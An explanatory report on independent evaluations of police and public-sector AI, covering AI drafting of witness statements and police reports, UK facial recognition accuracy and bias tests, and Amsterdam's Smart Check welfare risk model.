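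In ADA's version, John took the phone and ended the emergency call, two deliberate acts that a prosecutor could use to argue that he meant to stop the victim from getting help. In the officer's version, he knocked the phone away. That may also have been deliberate, but it could have happened in a struggle, and the officer's version does not say whether the call ended. If the victim signed ADA's version and then told the court that John had knocked the phone away, the defence could ask why her account had changed. Having an officer correct the draft would not fully solve this problem, because the defence could still ask about the earlier version.

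The two statements also differ on what happened the next day. In the officer's version, John asked for money, tried to take the victim's phone and pinned her down with his hands around her neck, but did not squeeze. In ADA's version, he tried to strangle her because she had locked her phone. This changes his motive and how serious the assault appears, and strangulation is a separate offence in England and Wales. ADA also replaced the date, 18 February 2024, with "a Sunday morning".

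Some of the differences may not be ADA's errors, because the officer may have misheard or simplified something. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird do not report which version matches the recording, though listening to it again would probably have settled the question. They estimate that a careful officer might rework half of the AI text in these extracts, and they ask whether an officer in a hurry would check the detail about the phone.

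### Extra work, and how far to trust the figures

ADA appears to have made more work for officers, according to the force's own data. Calls were 13% longer with the tool. When a call led to an investigation, officers spent six more minutes on the call and 48 more on paperwork. When there was no crime to record, they spent two more minutes on the call and 12 more on paperwork. The researchers put the average increase at 18.5 minutes per incident, or an estimated 43 to 67 minutes per shift. DESIblitz, a British Asian news site, had reported a claim that the tool would save officers an hour a day.

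These figures are only a rough guide. The force supplied them as summary data, which prevented some statistical tests, and the researchers considered the number of ADA calls too small to judge time reliably. Many officers worked on the video team for only three to six months and left just as they were getting good at using the tool. Some of the extra minutes on calls may also have gone into better interviews. Officers said they could look at the victim instead of typing, which left one free to ask about earlier incidents.

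Most users believed ADA had made statements quicker to prepare. An officer with dyslexia described "huge" time savings, while another found that rewriting a muddled draft took longer than writing a statement from scratch. Both could be right, since a draft helps a weak writer more than a strong one. An average for the whole team would hide this difference, and a force might do better to offer the tool only to officers who benefit from it.

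But a test of that idea would need far more than three users, chosen by someone outside the force. Here, the force's internal evaluation team picked the interviewees. No victims took part. A rape victim quoted by DESIblitz asked how anyone could trust such a tool to record what she had said.

In the comparison of statements, most of the AI and human statements described different incidents, so some of the differences in style may have come from the incidents themselves. More seriously, the researchers did not publish the number of factual errors per statement, so the AI's error rate cannot be compared with the officers'.

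Four closed cases were too few to give a useful error rate. Even if none had contained a serious error, the sample-size formula from the previous section would put the 95% upper limit on the serious-error rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. With fourteen statements and no serious errors, the limit would still be about 19%. The Hertfordshire evaluation did prove that the tool had a fault, because one invented sentence is enough, but a sample this small could not have shown that the tool was safe.

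Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that the first version had not proved the concept, but they supported further work on a second version, which was by then ready for testing. Officers had asked for a screen where they could confirm the people, places and times before the tool wrote anything. This might prevent many of the faults in the error log. The researchers also suggested trying simpler cases, such as shoplifting, and measuring how long officers spend on checks.

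No results for version 2 appear to be public. The Open University lists the project as complete, with the March 2025 report as its only output. This gap is serious because the force had already put the equivalent of two full-time officers into developing ADA, and other forces had begun similar work. All of them would benefit from knowing whether the revised tool still invents evidence.

Essex Police are being more cautious in testing Draft One, an American tool for drafting police reports. According to minutes published by Essex Open Data, the force uses it only in test environments, on material such as simple arrest statements by officers, and not on statements by victims or witnesses.

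### The randomised trial of Draft One

Axon, which makes body-worn cameras, also makes Draft One. The software transcribes a camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into the narrative part of a police report. It leaves gaps where it needs more information, and the officer must fill them in before signing. Axon launched the product in April 2024 with a claim from a customer, a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, whom Police Magazine quotes as saying that the department had spent 82% less time writing reports.

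In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues tested whether Draft One saved officers time writing reports at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. They registered their method before collecting the data. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video. For each of 755 reports, the researchers measured the time between opening the report in the records system and sending it to a supervisor.

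They found no significant difference. The table shows the main analysis and four others, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports included | Estimated effect of AI | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All, in minutes (main analysis) | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All, on a logarithmic scale | 2% faster | 20% faster to 20% slower |
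| All except the longest 5% | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
| Under four hours | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour | Less than a minute slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The main analysis is too imprecise to prove much, because a few reports had extremely long recorded times. An officer who opens a report, answers an emergency and returns to it the next day would record many hours, even if the writing itself was quick. The researchers planned the trial expecting report times to have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 47 minutes, but it was more than 500 minutes.

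A logarithmic scale reduces the influence of these extreme times and gives a much clearer result. Savings of 82% and 50% are both far outside the estimated range, but a saving of 10% is within it. The last three analyses point to an even smaller effect, although leaving out reports because they took a long time could distort the comparison. The trial therefore refutes the claims of large savings but doesn't prove that the tool saves no time.

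The Federation of American Scientists argues that many departments would save money if AI cut each officer's report writing by even tens of minutes a week. A trial would need to separate active writing time from interruptions to detect a saving that small, and it would probably need to include several departments.

Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons why drafting with AI may not make reports faster to complete. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, and they also have to enter details of each victim, witness, suspect and piece of property, which Draft One did not do for them. A better language model could reduce corrections, but officers would still have to enter this data and check the draft.

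The trial covered one department, and officers could opt out. The department had new shift commanders at the start and a police shooting in the final week, but random assignment should have spread such disruption fairly evenly between the two groups. The results may not apply to a rural force or to officers with months of practice with the tool. The trial also tested a 2024 product built on GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has long since surpassed.

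Manchester decided not to buy Draft One, which had saved no measurable time and would have displaced other spending. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams said the quote was about 11% of the department's budget after payroll. A wider package of Axon software would have taken 23%, or more than $500,000.

### What officers believed and what the clock showed

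*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025), published about a year after the trial, surveyed the same department's officers and supervisors. Of the officers who had used Draft One, 48% said it had saved them time. In the podcast, Adams called this belief empirically untrue and attributed it to confirmation bias.

A trial can find no average time saving even if some officers become faster and others slower, as officers in Hertfordshire described. But the survey found no significant difference between users and non-users in how much they thought the tool improved speed, so much of the enthusiasm may have come from expectation rather than use.

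Vendors and police departments have often relied on such impressions. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Axon staff, reports that users "claimed" to save 21.93 minutes per report, about 42% of the usual time. That figure is an average of what users said, although its two decimal places make it look like a measurement.

Departments' own figures also vary. KQED reports that officers in Campbell, California, estimated they saved about 50 hours in total in their first month. It also reports that Fort Collins police found a report took eight minutes on average with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, a saving of 65%, well below the 82% in Axon's publicity. If officers chose when to use the software, they may have used it more often for simple reports, which would make it look faster than it was.

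In a later trial with less favourable results, police in Anchorage, Alaska, used Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the deputy chief had hoped for significant time savings but did not find them, because checking the drafts used up much of the time gained. This was the department's own assessment, so it carries less weight than the randomised trial, but Anchorage had no obvious reason to understate the benefits of a product it was considering.

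| Test or claim | Time with AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins sergeant, in Police Magazine | 82% less | Customer testimonial |
| Fort Collins police, in KQED | 8 minutes, against 23 without AI | Department's comparison |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | About 42% less | Users' claims |
| Adams and colleagues | No significant difference | System timestamps, with random assignment |
| Anchorage, in EFF | No significant saving | Department's assessment |
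| Walley and Glasspoole-Bird | 18.5 minutes more per incident | Force's summary data |

Part of the disagreement may come from what people count as writing time. An officer sees a full page appear within seconds and compares that with half an hour of typing. The time spent checking, correcting and entering data is easier to forget, but a police chief who hopes to put more officers on patrol has to count it too.

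AI drafting might still save time in other jobs. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, quotes Adams on a 2026 study of software that writes up doctors' consultations. In the study, doctors saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, though they had volunteered and did no less work after hours. A similar saving would be welcome in policing, but it is much smaller than any saving claimed in Axon's publicity.

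### Are the reports any better?

Some buyers might accept a tool that saves no time if it improves the reports. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a double-blind study, also run by Axon, in which 24 experts compared 113 pairs of reports written with and without the system. On a five-point scale, the AI-assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). The two sets scored about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The researchers did not report a score for accuracy, which matters most if someone's liberty depends on the report.

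Adams and his co-authors later had 92 supervisors, who averaged about 22 years' experience of approving reports, rate the accuracy and overall quality of 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI, and they rated the overall quality of both kinds about the same. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

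This result is a cause for concern, but it does not prove that the AI reports were less accurate. The ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how many facts were wrong. Supervisors also rated six qualities, and with that many comparisons, a *p*-value of 0.038 for accuracy could easily be due to chance. Adams treats the AI reports' lower scores on all six as further evidence, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once, so the six scores are not independent.

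In the study's blind review, supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group. This also weakens the suggestion Adams and colleagues made after the first trial, that better drafts might save supervisors time by reducing the number of reports they send back.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced reports with three kinds of generative AI, checked them for factual errors, and found some that mattered, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In one assault case, the input recorded that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, without giving a reason. The AI wrote that the victim had *refused* to go, which could make the injuries seem less serious. Error rates varied between products and between types of report, so a department can't assume that a good result for one product applies to another.

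Researchers would find it hard to measure how often officers correct such errors in everyday use. They would need to compare the AI draft with the submitted report, but EFF found that drafts in Draft One disappeared once the officer closed the window. A force running a pilot would therefore need the supplier to keep the drafts.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

Newer systems can process a camera's video as well as its audio, so they could capture some of what a transcript leaves out, such as an injury or a gesture. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four of these systems on 27 public recordings from British police cameras, totalling 118 minutes. Each system had to list events, such as an officer using handcuffs, and transcribe the speech, attributing it to the right speaker.

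The system that did best on most measures combined several models, including GPT-5. Even so, 13.6% of the events it listed had no support in the footage, and it attributed 27.7% of the utterances to the wrong speaker. All four systems did worse on long recordings and noisy audio, which are common in police work.

These percentages do not predict how many errors would reach a finished report. The recordings came mainly from news outlets and included many serious incidents, so they were probably harder than routine footage. Two other AI models drafted the list of events for the answer key and people corrected it, so a system that found an event they had all missed would be marked wrong. No officer reviewed the output. The test does show that the kinds of error found in Hertfordshire still occurred in systems available in 2026. Nobody has yet published a randomised trial of how such systems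 affect finished police reports.

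## What did independent tests of police facial recognition reveal?

Facial recognition is easier to score than a witness statement, because a tester can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has tested four companies' face-matching software for the police since 2022. Police were already using one company's software to search for faces in the national police database. When the laboratory searched for Black and Asian people who were not in its test database, that software returned a stranger's face far more often than for white people. The size of the gap depended on the threshold, the similarity score required for a match. Police chiefs raised the threshold and then lowered it again more than a year before the public heard of the problem.

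### How a face search works

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of someone the police want to identify. It may come from a security camera, a doorbell, a phone or social media. The software compares the face with every photograph in a reference database and gives each pair a similarity score. It then ranks the photographs by score, discards any below a threshold and returns the rest as a candidate list, which may be empty or contain dozens of faces.

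A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image. If one seems to be the same person, the operator passes it to an investigating officer, who should check it again and look for other evidence. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on the Police National Database (PND), officers must treat a match as intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, not evidence. Forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against the PND's roughly 19 million custody photographs.

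A search for someone in the database should return that person's photograph, and the true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that do. A search for someone police have never photographed, such as a first-time burglar, should return nobody. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return someone anyway.

### Testing the national database

The Home Office, working with the policing chief scientific adviser's office, commissioned the laboratory to test version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software behind the PND's face search. The Home Office says it commissioned the test in winter 2023, and it published the results on 4 December 2025.

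The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The testers used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The pictures had been collected in 2022 for an earlier study (National Physical Laboratory, 2023), carried out for the Metropolitan Police, of software from the Japanese company NEC. The volunteers included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. Each posed for custody-style photographs and less formal pictures indoors and outdoors, and nearly all also took selfies.

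The testers mixed one custody-style picture of each volunteer into about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of the three ethnic groups. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in this database. For another 3,914 searches, they removed the volunteer's photograph, so any face returned was the wrong person. This was a laboratory test rather than a test on real cases, because none of the probe images came from an investigation.

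With no threshold, the correct photograph ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But the software then also returns a list of strangers for anyone not in the database, so the testers repeated the analysis at five threshold settings. The table uses their false positive rates to show how many out of 1,000 searches for people not in the database would return at least one wrong face.

| Threshold | Correct person found, if in the database | False results per 1,000: everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
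|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 27 | 40 | 55 | 0.4 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 131 | 186 | 237 | 24 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 326 | 437 | 510 | 116 | 716 |

Newspapers quoted the rates of false results at a threshold of 0.8, which were 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate for Black people is an average across both sexes, and it was much higher for women. A wrong face was returned in 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women, compared with 4 in 1,000 for Black men. False results also varied by age, with 52 per 1,000 for people in their twenties and 1 per 1,000 for those aged 42 or over.

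These rates are less precise than they look, because each volunteer supplied about ten pictures and a person with a common type of face may cause several errors. The published standard errors give 95% ranges of roughly 26 to 84 per 1,000 for Black people and 18 to 62 for Asian people. The standard error for white people is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that a single volunteer produced all of that group's false results. The claim that one group's rate is "100 times" another's therefore deserves little weight, but the gap itself is very unlikely to be due to chance.

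A false result harms the person whose old custody photograph appears on the list, not the unknown person in the probe image, though the two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory estimated the demographic mix of the people wrongly listed, assuming that the probe images followed the pattern of police arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates but only about 1% of the arrests in the calculation. Asian men would make up 27% of the false candidates and 7% of the arrests, while white men would make up 29% and 69%. The laboratory also points out that the mix of people the police search for can affect the candidate list more than bias in the software does.

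None of these rates carries over directly to the PND, which holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test database. A larger database contains more people who happen to resemble the suspect. The laboratory's rule of thumb is that ten times as many photographs will produce ten times as many false results, as long as these remain rare. On that basis, the 2 false results per 1,000 at a threshold of 0.85 could become about 200 per 1,000 on the PND. The gap between groups could also be narrower there because, judging by arrests, the PND appears to contain far more white men than the evenly balanced test database.

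### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, half of them for people in the test database. At a threshold of 0.9, they would find about 460 of those 500 people and get no false results from the other 500 searches. At 0.8, they would find about 35 more people and get about 14 false results. At 0.7, they would find only four more people but get about 150 more false results.

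At least with good photographs, lowering the threshold enough to find the last few correct matches also produces many more false ones. But even the right person may get a low score when the image is a blurred still from a shop camera, so a threshold that works well for selfies could exclude many genuine suspects. The laboratory accepts that forces may need to adjust the threshold to suit their images.

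Results also differed by race at a high threshold. At 0.9, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Missed matches may benefit offenders, but they can also leave missing or dead people unidentified, because police use these searches to identify them too.

### The dispute over the threshold

Signs of a problem appeared well before 2025. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, traces them to Home Office tests in 2022, the year after the search software was upgraded. Those tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Police forces continued to use the system after the tests.

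In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's work that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. NPCC documents that the journalists obtained show that the share of searches returning a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

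The public and the data regulator learned of the bias more than a year later. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had heard about the bias only the previous week. She called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. In the meantime, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

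The Home Office says the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances", and that an operator and an investigator have always had to check every candidate. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a new algorithm and asked the inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches. According to NPCC documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a PND face search by November 2025, though this depends on forces noticing and reporting their own mistakes. In the Biometric Update article *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec said later versions of its software are more accurate and much less biased.

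"Limited" understates a fault that affected women, Black people and everyone up to the age of 40, who together make up most of the population. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using, but the Home Office says that over 99% of searches at the operational setting find the right person, if that person is in the database. If this figure comes from the laboratory's results, the threshold was probably 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

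The forces still had a serious argument, because the share of searches producing a lead fell by three-quarters, from 56% to 14%, and some of the lost leads must have been correct. Nobody has published how many. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven correct matches in every hundred. The much larger fall in practice could mean that most of the lost leads were false, or that genuine suspects score badly in poor images.

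The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 3,813 probe images that Police Scotland searched against the PND in 2023–24. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that about 2% of Scottish searches succeeded and that the commissioner warned many custody photographs are too poor to match. If that 2% refers to matches that operators confirmed, and if other forces do no better, most of the leads in the 56% were wrong. However, the Scottish figure may rest on a different definition of a match.

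Police chiefs chose between the two thresholds without knowing how many offenders the higher one would miss or how many innocent people it would keep off the lists. The NPCC could have measured both by taking a few hundred old searches in which other evidence, such as DNA, later identified the suspect, and rerunning them at each threshold. To count false results, it would also have needed searches for people who had no custody photograph at the time.

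### Testing the replacement before using it

The Home Office commissioned the test for the new national matching service before the planned launch. It ran bidders' software itself in a competition and chose an algorithm from Idemia, a French company, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the results. The laboratory then tested Idemia's algorithm with the same volunteers and a nearly identical database.

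The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reported much better results. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave a perfect result for every group. (Each company uses its own scale, so these scores can't be compared with Cognitec's 0.8.) With Cognitec's software the two sets of scores overlapped, so no threshold could avoid both missed and false matches. Much of the difficult choice the NPCC faced in 2024 came from the age of the software rather than from facial recognition itself.

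Differences between groups reappeared when the testers moved the threshold outside the perfect range. At a low setting, the false positive rate was 5% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At a high setting, the software missed 5% of correct matches overall, 7.5% for Black people and 2.6% for Asian people, and this difference was statistically significant.

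A perfect score also shows that the test was too easy to find the software's limits. The volunteers included 60 Black women, and finding no errors among them is compatible with a problem that affects up to about 5% of Black women. The testers also found the ideal range of thresholds on the same pictures that they used to declare it perfect. The best-scoring stranger will often score higher in the PND's 19 million photographs than in a database of 180,000, and poor probe images will lower the scores of correct matches, so the gap between strangers' scores and those of correct matches could close.

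The Home Office plans to set the threshold using the laboratory's findings and other evidence, and to monitor the results. It said in December 2025 that an operational test would follow early in 2026. That test should show whether the gap persists in real images, provided that the Home Office publishes the results for each group.

### Planting volunteers in a crowd

Live facial recognition is harder to test, because ordinary use exposes only one kind of mistake. Officers will usually discover a false match when they check the person's identity, but nobody knows when the system misses a wanted person who walks past. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*, the force scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments in 2026 and received 173 alerts. These figures don't show how many people on the watchlist the system missed.

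Testers can count the people a system misses if they place volunteers in the crowd. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in 2022, including ones at Oxford Street and Piccadilly Circus. Each volunteer walked past the cameras ten times among the public. Staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge for each walk to record who had passed and when. Volunteers could talk or wear hats and sunglasses, but were not to look down at a phone or bunch together in one large group.

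The police kept the volunteers off that day's watchlist, so the test did not interfere with the operation. The laboratory later ran the recorded video through the software with its own watchlists. It counted a miss when the software failed to flag a volunteer who was on the list, and a false match when the software flagged a volunteer who was not. The testers held no identifying data on members of the public in the video and discarded any alerts about them. Because the recordings still exist, the laboratory could reuse the 2022 footage to test a product from Corsight, an Israeli company, and compare it with NEC's.

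At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised volunteers on 89% of their walks. To get enough false alerts to count, the testers used a watchlist of 180,000 people, then scaled the results down to estimate the rates for smaller lists. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, about 1 in 5,700 passers-by who were not on it would set off a false alert. With 1,800 people, the rate would be 1 in 57,000. Both rates are well within the College of Policing's guideline of less than 1 in 1,000.

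Even if a system wrongly flags only 1 in 5,700 people, a noticeable share of its alerts can be wrong. If 10,000 people walk past and five are on the watchlist, the system should find four or five of them and wrongly flag about two others. The share of correct alerts falls when fewer wanted people pass the camera. Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that academics who observed six Metropolitan Police trials found only eight of 42 matches were correct. The software used in those trials is now long out of date.

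The laboratory judged Corsight's software fair at thresholds of 55 and 63 but not at 50, where the false alert rate for the worst-affected group exceeded 1 in 1,000 with the larger watchlist. At 55, only three volunteers set off a false alert, even with 180,000 people on the watchlist. Three volunteers are too few to show a difference between groups unless that difference is very large.

### Two tests of the same system in Essex

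Essex Police also commissioned a live test from the University of Cambridge, in which 188 actors walked past the force's camera vans in Chelmsford. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, compared with 89% in the laboratory.

Neither team appears to have published an explanation of the gap. One plausible reason is that the laboratory ran software on video from well-planned deployments on bright days in London, while the Cambridge team tested the entire system as Essex used it, with the force's cameras, vans and settings. Even within the laboratory's footage, the recognition rate varied by location, from 84% on one day at Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. If local conditions explain most of the gap, a force cannot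 learn from a national test how many wanted people its own cameras will miss.

The Cambridge team also found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people from other groups. One of the researchers, Matt Bland, said that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). Unlike in the PND problem, the extra matches are correct, but it is still unfair if two equally wanted people run different risks of arrest. The laboratory's recognition rate was also higher for Black men (94%) than for white men (86%). That difference was not significant, but the two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone.

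False matches were rare in Chelmsford, but four of the six involved Black people, who supplied about 24% of the observations. If errors were unrelated to race, Black people would account for at least four of six about 3% of the time. The Cambridge researchers called the result "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, and six errors are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. It is therefore odd that Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force's account of the tests, states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

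The force responded to the results by pausing deployments, asking Corsight to improve the software and seeking advice from its ethics committee and from Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser. Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because the system would miss too many dangerous offenders. The committee told the force not to ignore either study and to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). Essex resumed deployments in spring 2026 with the threshold at 55.

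Before these tests, Essex had planned to set its threshold at "0.6 or above". Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, pointed out that this number came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, which Essex did not use. The laboratory warns against applying one algorithm's threshold to another because each algorithm has its own scale. A force that copies a safe setting from another product without testing its own software takes a technical risk. It also takes a legal risk after the 2020 Bridges judgment, which faulted South Wales Police for failing to check its software for bias.

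### What happens after the match

In the laboratory's database tests, the faces in the probe images were in focus and unobstructed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the reference photographs came from the same 2022 collection as the probes. A real search may be harder, such as comparing a grainy face under a hood with a custody photograph from ten years earlier. The tests also covered only three broad ethnic groups, so they cannot show how the software performs for Chinese or mixed-race people, for example.

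The laboratory measured what the software returned and expressly left out whether operators would correct its bias. This is the larger omission, because the Home Office's whole defence of the PND search depends on the operators and investigators who check the candidates. A careful operator could remove nearly all of the false results in the table, but one who trusts the ranking could pass them on. The software picks strangers who closely resemble the suspect, so these are also the mistakes a person will find hardest to spot.

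The inspection that the Home Office had requested supplied some evidence in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's coverage. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that others acted on a match without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, heavy reliance on the match led to inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The safeguards clearly do not always work as the Home Office described them, but the published coverage gives no rate for any of these failings, so it does not show how many false candidates get past the checks.

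A fuller test would also measure what officers do with the search results. Testers could take closed cases in which the offender's identity is certain, run the original images through the software and give the candidate lists to operators and investigators who do not know the answer. Some lists should not include the offender. This would show how many innocent people officers would have gone on to question or arrest, which matters more to the public than the software's error rate. Neither the laboratory nor the Home Office has published such a figure for the PND, after more than a decade of searches.

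## What have public agencies learned from testing risk scores, or from failing to test them?

Risk scores are much harder to check than face matches because they are predictions, for example that a benefit claim contains a serious error or that a gang will exploit a child, and an agency usually learns the truth only about the people it investigates. Amsterdam tested a score for welfare applications on real cases and dropped it when it failed. In Bristol, the council and the police used scores for children for years, relying on a test that the model could hardly have failed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, shows how much harm a government can do when it automates a calculation without comparing the results with real cases.

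### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a suspicious one to the city's investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. The applicant may also have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of its AI model and data on the results.

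In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to replace caseworkers in choosing which applications to investigate. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model scored each application on 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect.

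The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer variables but still wanted the experiment stopped. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Amsterdam trained Smart Check, its welfare fraud algorithm, on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model could reproduce that bias.

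### Four ways to measure fairness

The journalists compared how the first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the answer depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
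| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures. On the last, it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted every group to bear an equal share of needless investigations.

No imperfect model can give equal results on all these measures if the groups really differ in the share of people who deserve investigation. Let *p* be that share for a group, *w* the share of the group's flags that are wrong and *r* the model's recall for the group. The share flagged among people who do not deserve investigation is then *p*/(1 − *p*) × *w*/(1 − *w*) × *r*. If two groups have the same *w* and *r* but different *p*, the result must differ too. The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for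 the others. But those percentages come from the judgements of past caseworkers and investigators, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is real.

### From old applications to live ones

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

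The city measured its caseworkers the same way, which agencies rarely do before they replace staff with software. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

The designers then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and being labelled as worth investigating, and the gap in wrongful flags nearly disappeared. The designers made no similar correction for other groups, and the model became less fair to full-time parents. The share of flags that were wrong also came to differ more between Dutch and non-Dutch people.

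Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that the new version of the model appeared to be 20% better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed checking. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city told residents that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated most groups more equally.

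In the 2023 live pilot, which covered about 1,600 applications, the model sent more people for investigation than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. Its bias had also changed direction.

| | Whom it wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, old applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
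| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The extra investigations probably happened because the model had trained on cases in which more than half the people deserved investigation, which made the threshold too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. If the pilot had equal numbers of men and women and the model wrongly flagged 80 people, about 44 would be women and 36 men, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

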